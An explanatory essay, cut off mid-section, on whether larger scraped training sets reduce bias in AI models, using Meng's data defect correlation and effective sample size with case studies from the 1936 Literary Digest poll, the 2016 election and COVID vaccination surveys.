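# Can more scraped training data correct for biased sampling?

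## The claim, and what "bias" means in it

Companies train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on enormous collections of text and images, much of which programs have automatically copied, or "scraped", from public web pages. Language models learn from the text to write and answer questions, and image models learn from the pictures and captions to recognise things or draw them. Both kinds of model reproduce patterns in their training data, including its imbalances. Some people and places supply far more of the web than their numbers would suggest, and researchers have repeatedly found models that work worse for some groups than for others or repeat stereotypes about them.

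Developers often reply that collecting enough data from enough places will make the data less lopsided. Survey statisticians have reason to doubt this, because a huge self-selected sample can give a worse answer than a small random one. Whether this also applies to AI models depends a good deal on what people mean by "bias" and what developers claim.

### From web page to model

Web scraping starts with a crawler, a program that opens a page, saves it, follows its links and repeats. Many developers instead use the free archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has operated since 2007. Common Crawl (2024) reported that the archive held more than 250 billion pages and was growing by 3 to 5 billion a month. It estimated that the archive supplies 70–90% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) for nearly all large language models. Its crawler does not log in to private sites or bypass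 paywalls, and it skips pages whose owners have asked crawlers to stay away.

Saved pages are messy, so developers extract the useful part. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how they remove "next" buttons, "read more" prompts and counts of likes. Developers then use automatic rules to discard whole items that look broken, duplicated, explicit or poor in quality, and these rules affect whose material stays in the dataset.

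Filtering can remove most of a scraped dataset. The makers of LAION-5B, a public collection of image links with captions, started with about 50 billion image-and-text pairs and discarded 90% of them, according to the Copyright Office. Brooks (2023), then Stability AI's head of public policy, wrote in *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks* that the company trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on two billion of the remaining pairs, or roughly one in twenty-five of the original pairs.

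Developers often merge several collections and repeat the sources they favour, such as Wikipedia, to give them more weight. They then train a model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. For text, the training software feeds in a passage, compares the model's predicted next token with the real one, and slightly adjusts the parameters to make the real one more probable. After many repetitions, this produces a foundation model, a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks.

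Companies usually train the model further before releasing it to the public. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls this stage post-training and describes its aim as aligning the model with human values and preferences. Developers can try to reduce bias at this stage without changing the scraped data. Anthropic's *Notification of Inquiry Regarding Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023) described a method in which an AI model uses written principles, some of them meant to reduce bias, to choose among candidate answers. A chatbot that shows little bias is therefore weak evidence that the scraped data was unbiased.

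Data scale is the number of distinct training examples, and model scale is the number of parameters. Developers often increase both together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed the bias.

### What the data is a sample of

Suppose a pollster wants to know what a country's adults think. Those adults are her target population. The adults she could reach through her list of telephone numbers are her sampling frame, and the people she interviews are her sample. If she selects them so that everyone in the frame has a known, nonzero chance of being chosen, she has a probability sample; if everyone has the same chance, it is a simple random sample. Selection bias is the error that arises when the people she includes differ systematically from the people she leaves out. It can arise from the frame, because some adults have no telephone, or afterwards, because some never pick up.

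Scraped data fits this scheme awkwardly. The target population depends on the model's purpose. It might be everyone who will use a chatbot, or every kitchen in the world for a program that recognises kitchen objects. The frame is the content of public pages that a crawler can reach, and the sample is what remains after filtering. Nobody knows the chance that a given person's writing ends up in the data, except that it is zero for someone whose words never appear online. Common Crawl describes its archive as "samples of the public Internet", which is reasonable as long as readers don't take "samples" in the pollster's sense or assume that the public internet represents the public.

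Checking the match is also hard. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) reports that OpenAI had urged European officials to be careful about requiring disclosure of demographic or regional characteristics of training data. The company argued that developers may not be able to identify these without complex and expensive analysis. Without this information, developers can't correct for an underrepresented group as a pollster can when she knows her sample has too few young people.

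### Two versions of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that enough data removes bias by itself, wherever the data came from. A weaker version is only that volume and variety together help. Developers who mention bias in print mostly make the weaker claim, and some of the best-known statements about broad data do not mention bias.

Most of these statements come from arguments over copyright, where developers want permission to train on other people's work. In 2025 the UK government was consulting on whether to allow this without a licence. Google responded that training requires "billions of data points", with varied perspectives and different forms of language, "to help guard against bias". The word "help" makes this the weak form of the claim. Google repeated the claim a little later without "help", arguing that training that guards against bias will involve billions of items,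 and that paying for so many becomes prohibitively complex. Both passages mention varied perspectives, but the second relies more on the number of items.

OpenAI does not make this argument in its submission to the same consultation. It refers to the "quantity and diversity of data needed to train advanced models" and worries that only the richest companies could get that data. OpenAI's other statements also concern capability. *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) says that more diverse datasets give models more diverse knowledge and languages, and *Data Partnerships* argues for the broadest possible dataset so that models understand all subjects and cultures. The trade group BSA (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, likewise wrote that large and diverse datasets reduce errors and the risk of copying protected works. It mentioned bias only as something to test for after the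 model is built.

Brooks did mention bias, telling the US Senate that access to "large and diverse datasets" helps to make AI "safer, more effective, and less biased". In the same answers, he recommended that developers assess a dataset for bias before training on it, and correct any shortcomings by retraining or adding data. Developers would have little need to do this if more data were enough to remove bias. Neither he nor Google cited a measurement of bias in support.

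Other companies have argued the converse. The Copyright Office lists Meta, Anthropic, Stability AI, and Microsoft and GitHub (in a joint filing) among those who told it that limits on training content would lead to bias and inaccuracy. Meta imagined a model trained only on books old enough to be out of copyright, which would misunderstand modern customs and keep the discriminatory attitudes of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The example is persuasive, but it supports using more varied data, not just more data. The problem with those books is their age, and adding a million more from the same decades would leave the model just as old-fashioned.

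The legal scholar Amanda Levendowski developed the argument more fully in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018). She wrote that copyright pushes developers towards data that is easy to get and legally safe, even when it is demonstrably biased. Her examples include the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Authors Alliance's *Amanda Levendowski on Fair Use for Fairer AI* (2018) notes that researchers have used these emails to study gender bias. Levendowski proposed using fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, to open up better sources. Fast Forward Labs' *Bias Mitigation Using the Copyright Doctrine of Fair Use* (2017), a response to her argument, accepts the legal reasoning but doubts that wider access would provide the fix her title promises. It argues that access might reduce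 bias but would be very unlikely to fix it, since nothing suggests that recent textbooks, for example, are less biased than Wikipedia.

The closest statement to the strong form comes from a journalist. In Computer Weekly's *Microsoft and Meta quizzed on AI copyright*, the reporter writes in their own voice that language models need "vast swathes" of web data to "improve accuracy and reduce bias", without mentioning variety. People seem to use the strong form as shorthand more than they defend it at length. It still needs testing because the weak form combines volume with variety, and one can increase without the other. A developer who runs the same crawler for another year adds volume but may not add variety.

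### Size and diversity

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made this point in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of ever-larger language models. "Size doesn't guarantee diversity", they wrote. They pointed out that internet access is uneven, that some people with access post much more than others, and that harassment drives certain groups away from the large platforms. Crawlers then tend to miss sites with few links to them, and filters remove still more text. If each step favours people who were already prominent, collecting more text through the same steps adds more text from the same people.

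Bender and her colleagues argued that developers should choose and document their data deliberately, and supported this with some figures on who uses which sites. They did not train models on datasets of different sizes to measure the effect on bias, and they did not deny that text from missing groups would help. Their position is compatible with the weak claim but contradicts the strong one.

### Noise and selection are different problems

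The opposite intuition, that scale makes up for bad data, has evidence behind it, but that evidence concerns noise rather than biased sampling. In 2021 Chao Jia and colleagues at Google presented ALIGN, a vision-language model, which learns from pairs of images and text to match images with their descriptions. Earlier teams had cleaned their captions carefully. Jia's team used more than a billion images with the descriptions web authors had given them, with only light filtering, and concluded that the scale of the collection could make up for its noise. In a direct comparison, a carefully cleaned collection gave the better model when both had the same number of pairs, but the noisy data overtook it with about four times as many.

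Noise here means error with no consistent direction. One caption is a file name, another describes the wrong photograph, and a third is an advertisement. Such errors tend to cancel out in large samples. Suppose the heights of adults in a country have a standard deviation (a measure of spread, written σ) of 10 centimetres. The average of a simple random sample of *n* people will typically miss the true average by about σ/√*n*, which is 1 centimetre for 100 people and 0.1 centimetres for 10,000. Imprecise measuring would increase the spread, but a larger sample would still reduce the error.

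Now suppose the volunteers all come from an online basketball forum whose members are on average 8 centimetres taller than the population. With 100 volunteers, the estimate is about 8 centimetres too high, give or take one. With 10,000, it is still 8 centimetres too high, give or take very little. The extra volunteers remove most of the noise but none of the selection bias, so a careless reader has more confidence in the wrong number.

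So the ALIGN result does not bear directly on the claim about bias. Mislabelled kitchens are noise, and a billion photographs can outweigh them. If nearly all the photographs come from kitchens in rich countries, a billion more from the same sources will show those kitchens in more detail without correcting the bias. In practice, noise and selection bias are harder to separate. Captions may be worse in some languages than in others, and then the noise affects particular groups and starts to act like a selection effect. The height example also holds the sources fixed, whereas a real dataset may add new sources as it grows, which can reduce the selection bias or make it worse.

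### Four things people call bias

Google did not specify which bias its billions of data points would guard against. "Bias" can mean at least four things, and more data could plausibly affect each differently, so each is tested separately below.

Bias in the pollster's sense is a wrong estimate of an average for a whole population. A restaurant's online rating has this bias if it reflects the delighted and furious customers but misses everyone who had an ordinary dinner. A language model has it if it puts support for a policy at 70% in a country where half the adults support it. The basketball forum is the simplest case, and more data alone did not correct the estimate there.

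Representation bias is a model's tendency to prefer one group's label when nothing in the image or text justifies it. For example, a photo app that must tag distant figures in raincoats as men or women might pick "man" almost every time. Brooks seems to have meant something similar when he wrote of checking whether an image model "fairly represents" a community. This bias probably depends more on each group's share of the training data than on the total amount of data, but that is a guess until someone varies the two separately.

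Association bias is a tendency to link a group with a trait or a role. For example, a search for pictures of a secretary brings up women, and a search for a boss brings up men. Meta's old books, with their discriminatory attitudes, are mostly a case of this bias. It is the most difficult kind for the claim because it can remain even when the sampling is perfect. If most secretaries in a country are women, a faithful sample of its photographs will contain that pattern, and a model that learns the sample well will learn it too. Fast Forward Labs' doubt about textbooks also concerns association bias. Better sampling would help only where the web exaggerates the link.

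Performance disparity is a difference in accuracy between groups, regions or income levels. For example, a voice assistant might understand a newsreader but keep mishearing someone with a strong regional accent. The case for collecting more data is strongest for this kind of bias. A group that makes up 1% of the data contributes 10,000 examples to a dataset of a million and 10 million to a dataset of a billion. Its share is the same, but a model may need only a certain number of examples to perform tolerably well, so accuracy for the small group could rise a long way. It is less certain that the gap between groups would close, since the larger group's accuracy may rise too.

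## Why a large nonrandom sample can be worse than a small random one

Sampling the basketball forum gave nearly the same wrong height with 100 volunteers as with 10,000. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Xiao-Li Meng, 2018) derives an equation that covers every such case. It separates the effect of the amount of data from the effect of how the data were selected, so one can calculate how far more data can make up for biased selection.

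Suppose a town has a million adults, and exactly half of them want a tram. The council puts a questionnaire on its website, and supporters of the tram are 1.2 times as likely to answer it as everyone else. If 1.2% of the supporters and 1% of the others answer, the council gets 6,000 answers from supporters and 5,000 from the others. Of these 11,000 answers, 54.5% favour the tram, compared with 50% of the town's adults.

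### The error of an average

For each adult in the town, *y* is 1 if they are a supporter and 0 otherwise, and *R* is 1 if they answered and 0 otherwise. The average of *y* over the town is the share of supporters, 0.5. The average of *R*, written *f*, is the share of the population that the council has recorded, which here is 0.011.

To get the sample average, the council adds up *y* for the people who answered and divides by how many there were. Multiplying *y* by *R* has the same effect as keeping only those people, because it turns everyone else into a zero. So

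sample average = (average of *R* × *y*) / (average of *R*) = 0.006 / 0.011 = 0.545,

where both averages run over the whole town. Subtracting the true average gives the error:

error = (average of *R* × *y* − *f* × average of *y*) / *f* = (0.006 − 0.0055) / 0.011 = 0.045.

The numerator of that fraction is the covariance of *R* and *y*, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is zero when answering is unrelated to wanting a tram, and positive when supporters answer more often.

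A correlation is a covariance divided by the standard deviations of both variables, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. The standard deviation of *R*, which is 1 for a share *f* of the town and 0 for the rest, is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). If σ is the standard deviation of *y*, and ρ is the correlation between *R* and *y*, then the covariance equals ρ × √(*f*(1 − *f*)) × σ. Dividing by *f* gives Meng's identity:

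error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ.

For the town, this is 0.0096 × 9.48 × 0.5, or 0.045 again. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation and uses it to measure data quality. The middle factor measures data quantity and falls to zero when the council has recorded everyone. The last factor, σ, measures how difficult the problem is. If the whole town agreed about the tram, σ would be zero and a single answer would be enough.

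The identity is only algebra, so it holds for any set of true answers, whether or not the sample is random, the town is large or the answers follow a bell curve. To show what happens when answers are false, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, imagine a perfectly random sample from a population in which half the people are vaccinated, with an interviewer so intimidating that everyone claims to be. The estimate is wrong by 50 percentage points even though the selection was random. Putting that error into the identity and solving for ρ would give a large number that had nothing to do with who was in the sample.

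The correlation also varies by question within the same dataset. The council's answers might be badly skewed on trams but good for estimating how many adults are left-handed. The council can't calculate ρ from its own answers, because everyone in them has *R* = 1 and there is nobody to compare them with. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding the correlation takes additional information or modelling assumptions. For example, a later referendum would reveal the town's true average, which the council could then use to calculate ρ.

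### What the answers are worth

A correlation of 0.0096 looks negligible partly because ρ can only take a narrow range of values when *f* is small. Meng shows that the share of people recorded and the share holding a view limit how large ρ can be. In an evenly split town where 1.1% of adults answer, ρ could not exceed about 0.105 even if every answer came from a supporter. The council's correlation is one eleventh of that maximum.

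A more intuitive measure is the effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error (the average of the squared misses). A simple random sample of *m* people typically misses by σ/√*m*, so its mean squared error is σ²/*m*, as long as *m* is a small part of the population. Squaring Meng's identity gives ρ² × ((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ² for the biased sample. Setting the two equal, σ² cancels and

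effective sample size = (*f*/(1 − *f*)) / ρ².

With the town's numbers this comes to 121. A random sample of 121 adults would typically miss by 0.5/√121, or 4.5 percentage points, the same as the council's 11,000 answers. A random sample of 500 would typically miss by only 2.2 points.

For yes-or-no questions, a second version of Meng's formula shows why the number is so low. It divides *f* by the gap between the two groups' response rates, squares the result, and divides that by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true share who say yes. In the town, *f* is 1.1% and the gap is 0.2 percentage points, so the ratio is 5.5. Its square is 30.25, and dividing by *p*(1 − *p*), which is a quarter here, gives 121. If the council advertised its questionnaire and ten times as many people from each group answered, *f* and the gap would both rise tenfold. The ratio would still be 5.5, because it depends on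 the relative imbalance between the groups' response rates and not on the amount of data.

For an evenly split population, the formula reduces to ((*k* + 1)/(*k* − 1))², where supporters are *k* times as likely to answer as opponents. If they are twice as likely, the effective sample size is 9. At 1.05 times it is 1,681, and at 1.01 times it is 40,401. So a big biased sample can still be useful, but only if the imbalance is small, and the council can't check that from the answers it received.

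(Survey researchers also use an older "effective sample size", due to Kish, which counts only what a survey loses by giving some respondents more weight than others. As Kawano and colleagues point out, it does not include selection bias, so it can look healthy for a sample that is worth very little.)

For simplicity, the counts of 6,000 and 5,000 were exactly in proportion, but real counts would vary a little by chance. Allowing for that, 110 answers from the website are worth about 58 random ones, 1,100 are worth about 109, and 11,000 are worth about 120. More data helps at first by reducing the noise, but it adds little after the first thousand or two answers.

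### Does more data reduce the error?

People can read Meng's identity as supporting opposite conclusions about whether more data reduces the error. If ρ stays the same, more data does reduce it, even with biased selection, because the middle factor, √((1 − *f*)/*f*), shrinks as *f* grows.

Suppose the council goes from 11,000 answers to 110,000 and the correlation stays at 0.0096. The error falls from 4.5 percentage points to 1.4, and the effective sample size rises from 121 to about 1,345. But holding the correlation fixed assumes that selection becomes fairer as the sample grows. Only 51% of the 99,000 new people would have to support the tram, and over all 110,000 answers, supporters would be just 1.06 times as likely to answer as everyone else.

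Usually the selection mechanism stays the same as the sample grows. If the council leaves the questionnaire up for longer, the same sort of people keep finding it, and supporters remain 1.2 times as likely to answer. The bias then stays the same, and the correlation between supporting and answering rises just enough to offset the extra data.

| Adults recorded | Share of town (*f*) | Tram support in the sample | Correlation (ρ) | Effective sample size |
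|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 1.1% | 54.5% | 0.0096 | 121 |
| 110,000 | 11% | 54.5% | 0.032 | 121 |
| 550,000 | 55% | 54.5% | 0.10 | 121 |
| 916,667 | 91.7% | 54.5% | 0.30 | 121 |
| 950,000 | 95% | 52.6% | 0.23 | 361 |
| 990,000 | 99% | 50.5% | 0.10 | 9,801 |

The bias starts to fall at about 92% coverage, when every supporter has answered and any further answers must come from opponents. Until then, supporters answer at 1.2 times the rate of opponents, so the council could collect more than 900,000 answers and its estimate would be no more accurate than one from phoning 121 people at random.

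The correlation, ρ, can also change for reasons unrelated to the amount of data. Reinhart and Tibshirani model a population of two equal groups, in which 2% of one group and 0.5% of the other respond to a survey. The first group is also twice as likely to be vaccinated. As vaccination spreads through both groups, ρ rises although each group's response rate stays the same. They conclude that researchers should not treat ρ by itself as a measure of data quality, or compare it between surveys from different places or times. I would trust the effective sample size more as a measure of selection bias, or the ratio of response rates where it is known.

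### The big data paradox

As the number of answers grows, the error stays the same but the usual measure of uncertainty shrinks. Pollsters normally report a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the truth in 95 of 100 repetitions of the poll. With 110 answers from the website, the council would report support of between 45% and 64%, which includes the true 50%. With 1,100 it would report 51.5% to 57.5%, and with 110,000 it would report 54.2% to 54.8%. Neither of these ranges includes 50%. The interval has an even chance of containing the truth at about 480 answers and almost no chance by 3,000.

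Meng named this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues call large biased samples "doubly misleading", because the interval has the wrong centre and is far too narrow. They also write that small biases are "compounded" as the sample grows. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) that the same surveys would have been just as biased if they had been smaller, so it would be more accurate to say that the bias persists.

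Kuriwaki agreed that this was "exactly right", and defended "compounded" only in the sense that bias becomes a larger part of the total error. In the town, bias accounts for about 48% of the mean squared error with 110 answers and 99% with 11,000, although the bias is 4.5 points in both cases. Meng added that the paradox is a misperception rather than a mathematical contradiction. It disappears once people calculate the error bars from the total error, but they rarely can, because they don't know the bias.

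### Why the size of the population comes in

Textbooks teach that the size of the population hardly affects a poll's accuracy. Meng compares random selection to stirring a pot of soup, after which one spoonful is enough to judge it, however large the pot. In a simple random sample from a population of *N* people, the correlation ρ is typically around 1/√*N*, because the average of ρ² is 1/(*N* − 1). As the population grows, ρ shrinks just enough to cancel the effect of the population's size.

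Self-selection has no such guarantee. Meng shows that the error of any sample average, measured in standard errors of a simple random sample of the same size, is √(*N* − 1) × ρ. If ρ stays fixed as the population gets larger, this relative error grows with √*N*, which Meng calls the law of large populations. The council's estimate is off by 9.6 standard errors. A country of 100 million with the same response rates would collect 1.1 million answers, and its estimate would be off by 96 standard errors.

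The country's estimate is still 54.5%, so its error in percentage points has not grown. The result sounds much worse because the country's estimate is compared with a random sample a hundred times as large as the one used for the town, and so ten times as precise.

The law also assumes that the correlation stays fixed, which can be an odd assumption. If the country collected only 11,000 answers and ρ were still 0.0096, supporters would have to be about 22 times as likely to answer as anyone else, and about 96% of the answers would come from them. If supporters were 1.2 times as likely to answer, as before, the estimate would be 54.5% and the relative error would be about the same as the town's. So a larger population does not by itself make a given selection mechanism more biased.

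Election data fit the law, but they do not always distinguish a fixed correlation from a fixed mechanism. For instance, Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found effective sizes of only 12 to 22 for state samples of 85 to 4,222 people. The survey had recorded a roughly similar share of each state's voters, and when *f* hardly varies, the two readings predict nearly the same thing.

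The law's lesson that a dataset's size means little until one compares it with the population does carry over. In Meng's example, a dataset that covers half the population, with a correlation of 0.05, has an effective size of at most 400, whether that half is 50,000 people or 115 million.

A large nonrandom dataset can still be more accurate than a small random survey if it covers enough of the population. Meng compares a random 1% survey to which 60% of people respond with an administrative dataset that covers 80% of the population. The administrative dataset has the smaller error unless its correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. With 50% coverage, the threshold falls to about 13 times. If the two correlations are similar, the large dataset has a much smaller error. But if the two have the same selection ratio instead, such as the tram supporters' 1.2, both are biased by the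 same 4.5 points, and the large dataset's only advantage is less noise.

Pollsters can also limit self-selection to a smaller group by contacting people at random. Bailey (2024) argues in *Contemporary Polling and Nonignorable Nonresponse* that the error then depends on the response rate and no longer on the population size. If the council rang 2,000 random adults and half answered, people would be selecting themselves from those 2,000 instead of from a million. This removes any bias in who hears about the poll, but not in who agrees to take part. If supporters were still 1.2 times as likely to answer, the council would get 54.5% again.

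### Which population a web crawl samples

For a web-trained model, *f* depends on the target population. The narrowest is good-quality text on the public web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts typical training sets at between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, and *Common Corpus* (2025) reports that even a very small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, trained on 36 trillion. Some of these tokens may be repeats, so there could be less distinct text. According to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that developers would run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. If that is right, *f* for this population is approaching 1, and the error in describing the average of such text is approaching zero.

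A wider population is everything people have written, including private messages, letters, school essays and posts behind a login. Nobody seems to have a good count of it, but *f* must be far smaller. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a still wider population, the set of all facts, and notes that the share in any finite training set tends to zero as the number of facts grows without limit. The share a dataset covers therefore depends on which population is meant, and can range from nearly all to almost none.

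If the model is supposed to represent people, *f* is the share of people whose writing is in the data, however much each of them wrote. The number of tokens can double without changing *f* if the new text comes from people already in the data, such as prolific bloggers.

Suppose that 60% of the town's tram supporters and 50% of the other adults write something online, and that a crawler saves a page by every one of them. The crawler then covers 550,000 people, of whom 54.5% want a tram. That figure is correct for townspeople who write online, because the data includes all of them, but as a sample of the town's adults the data matches the third row of the table, with an effective size of 121. The other 450,000 adults have published nothing for the crawler to find, so coverage stops at 55%, short of the 92% at which the bias would begin to fall.

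When data passes through several stages of selection, according to Bradley and colleagues, the population size that matters most is usually the one at the first stage where the sample stops being representative. For a crawl meant to represent people, that stage comes before the crawler starts, when some people write in public and others do not. This rule describes the worst case, in which the biases of the stages add up, but a later stage, such as filtering, could happen to cancel some of the earlier bias.

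## Large surveys checked against known answers

Nobody can measure selection bias from a sample alone, so the best evidence comes from the few cases where the true answer later became known from another source, such as election results for opinion polls or official vaccination records for health surveys. Researchers have made this comparison for a 1936 magazine poll, polling on the 2016 US election and two enormous surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each case, the estimate of a simple average was far less accurate than the sample size suggested. The pandemic surveys also started a debate about whether large surveys should be judged by how accurately they estimate an average.

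### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The *Literary Digest* was an American weekly that polled voters by post before presidential elections. It picked the winner in all five elections from 1916 to 1932, according to History Matters, a history-teaching website. In 1936 the Democratic president, Franklin Roosevelt, faced the Republican Alf Landon. The magazine sent cards to about 10 million people, according to *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012). It took most of the names from telephone directories and car registration lists, and the rest from sources such as club rosters and voter rolls. Nearly 2.4 million cards came back.

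The final count was 1,293,669 for Landon and 972,897 for Roosevelt, with a few for other candidates. The magazine therefore forecast 54% for Landon and 41% for Roosevelt. Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote and 523 of the 531 electoral votes, according to LibreTexts' *The Presidential Election of 1936*.

Excluding minor candidates, Roosevelt had 42.9% of the cards and 62.5% of the votes, so the poll missed by 19.6 percentage points. A random sample of six voters would typically miss by about as much, so the 2.4 million cards had an effective sample size of about six. For the poll to miss by that much, Landon voters had to be about 2.2 times as likely as Roosevelt voters to receive and return a card.

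George Gallup, who was just starting his polling organisation, predicted that Roosevelt would win. He surveyed 50,000 people, according to DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election*. The history blog Fascinating Politics puts his forecast for Roosevelt at 54%, about 7 points too low. Gallup did not use a random sample either. His interviewers filled quotas for things like age, sex and income, and largely chose whom to approach. He also surveyed just 3,000 people to predict the *Digest*'s result, and expected it to give Roosevelt 44%, close to the 43% it reported. The magazine could have got almost the same wrong result from a few thousand cards as it did from millions.

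### The mailing list or the missing replies

Textbooks usually blame the sampling frame, which in this case was the mailing list. During the Depression, people with telephones and cars were richer than average and therefore, according to this explanation, more Republican. The other possibility is nonresponse bias, where the list was adequate but Landon's supporters were more eager to return their cards.

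The main evidence comes from May 1937, when Gallup asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* card and whether they had returned it. The political scientist Peverill Squire analysed the answers in 1988 and found that the *Digest* would have picked the right winner if everyone on its list had replied. He still thought the list was the bigger problem, and roughly estimated that it caused 11 points of the error and nonresponse caused 7.

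Lusinchi reanalysed the same poll after correcting for its excess of repliers. Of the 764 people who remembered getting a card, 64% claimed to have returned it, when the true rate was 24%. With the repliers scaled back to their proper share, 56.6% of the people on the mailing list favoured Roosevelt. That is 5.9 points below his share of the vote, and Lusinchi attributes those points of the error to the list. The other 13.7 points came from who replied. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters sent their cards back, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's. Even among owners of cars or telephones, 53.9% had voted for Roosevelt, and only people who owned both leaned towards Landon.

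Lusinchi acknowledges that the exact split between the list and nonresponse is uncertain. Gallup's poll contained too many Roosevelt voters, and there was no official figure for correcting the answers of people who hadn't replied to the *Digest*. Lusinchi applied the same correction to them as to the repliers. Without that correction, the list would account for only about 2 points of the error and nonresponse for nearly 18.

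Some of the best evidence against the textbook explanation comes from the magazine's own polling. In Chicago and two Pennsylvania cities, it sent cards to between a third and all of the registered voters, so telephone and car ownership had little effect on who received one. The results there matched its national ones. Only one in five of the Chicago voters who were sent cards replied, and the editors wondered in print why so many of the replies came from Republicans.

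By Lusinchi's estimate, adding poorer households to the mailing list could have removed about 6 points of the error, but sending another 10 million cards to the same sort of people would have removed none of it. Even if the magazine had sent a card to every voter in the country, it would have heard only from people who cared enough to reply.

### What weighting would have done

The *Digest* also asked people how they had voted in 1932, and it could have used their answers to correct the sample. Too few of the returned cards came from people who had voted for Roosevelt in 1932. Giving each of those cards more weight, and each card from his opponents' voters less, makes the sample match the known 1932 result.

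Runestone Academy, which publishes online textbooks, calculates that weighting raises Roosevelt's share of the two-candidate vote from 42.9% to 49.7%. Applied state by state, weighting switches ten states to Roosevelt, including New York and California. This gives him 26 states and a narrow majority of 276 electoral votes, so the magazine would have forecast the right winner.

It would still have been wrong about the vote by more than 12 points. In terms of effective sample size, weighting would have raised the value of the poll from about six random voters to about 14. The method assumes that people remembered their 1932 vote correctly, and that those who didn't reply had changed their minds since then at the same rate as those who did. The second assumption looks doubtful. Someone who had voted for Roosevelt and then turned against him had a grievance to express, and a free postcard to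 express it on. (Later researchers got much better results from weighting a very lopsided poll of Xbox users, but they had more information about each person.)

### The 2016 election

Meng estimated the data defect correlation, ρ, for voters in the 2016 US presidential election, using the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 people. Official records confirmed that 35,829 of them had voted. Meng compared these people's stated preferences with the actual result in each state and solved his identity for ρ.

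The correlations scattered around zero for Hillary Clinton's supporters, but for Donald Trump's they centred near −0.005 and nearly all were negative. The two sets are not exact opposites because people could also say they were undecided or preferred a third party. The usual 95% confidence interval contained Clinton's true share in 26 of the 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.), but it contained Trump's in only three, all among the places with the fewest voters.

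To show what a correlation of −0.005 can do, Meng imagined pooling all the major polls from the last weeks of the campaign. He guessed that together they might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. The formula for effective sample size then gives

(0.01/0.99) / 0.005² ≈ 404,

so 2.3 million responses would be worth about 400 random ones. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, not the 0.06 points that the size of the pool suggests. It takes very little to cause this. In an evenly split electorate, it would happen if 0.95% of Trump's supporters responded and 1.05% of everyone else did.

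The 2.3 million responses are hypothetical, and the figure of 400 assumes they have the same correlation as a much smaller survey. That survey's 35,829 confirmed voters were only about 1 in 3,800 of the people who voted. At that coverage, a correlation of −0.005 corresponds to an error of roughly 15 points in Trump's share, compared with 2.5 points at 1% coverage. If the pooled polls had shared the survey's relative imbalance instead of its correlation, they would have been only as informative as a random sample of about 10 voters. Meng also deliberately left the survey unweighted to study the raw selection, whereas pollsters publish adjusted figures. His calculation illustrates how sensitive a huge sample is to a small imbalance, but it does not measure how accurate the 2016 polls were.

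### Three surveys of vaccination

The pandemic provided a cleaner test, because surveys of very different sizes estimated the same quantity at the same time. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (*Nature*, 2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three of these surveys with official figures for the share of American adults who had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected the official figures from state and local offices, and none of the surveys used them to adjust its estimates.

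| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | About 250,000 a week | About 75,000 a wave | About 1,000 a wave |
| Who could receive an invitation | Active Facebook users | Households whose email address or mobile number the Census Bureau had (about 81% of its address list) | Members of a standing panel, whom Ipsos had found by writing to a random sample of addresses |
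| Share of invited people who took part | 1% | 6–8% | 50% |
| Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |
| 95% intervals containing the CDC figure | Practically none | Almost none | 10 of 11 |

The smallest survey was the most accurate by a wide margin. All three were within a few points of the truth in January, and their errors grew as vaccination spread. The CDC's figures could have been somewhat off, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the comparison allowing for a 5% error in them. With that allowance, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 14 to 20 points, the Census survey by 11 to 17, and the Axios–Ipsos poll by 1 to 7.

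The Facebook survey collected a quarter of a million responses a week, but in April its effective sample size was below 10. For this one purpose, a random sample of ten people would have been as informative. Yet the survey's confidence intervals are too narrow to see on a chart of the results. By May, the Census survey's effective sample size was more than 99% smaller than its number of responses.

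The small poll probably succeeded more because of its design than its size. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home, and half of the people it invited to each wave took part. They had already agreed to join a panel, so this rate is not directly comparable with the other two. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC figure.

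### Why weighting did not rescue the Census survey

The Facebook survey's organisers weighted the answers by age, gender and state but not by education or race. In late March, people with at most a high-school education made up 39% of American adults but only 21% of the weighted sample. Black adults made up 12% of the population but 6% of the sample. Both groups were less likely than average to have had a vaccine, so including too few of them pushed the estimate up.

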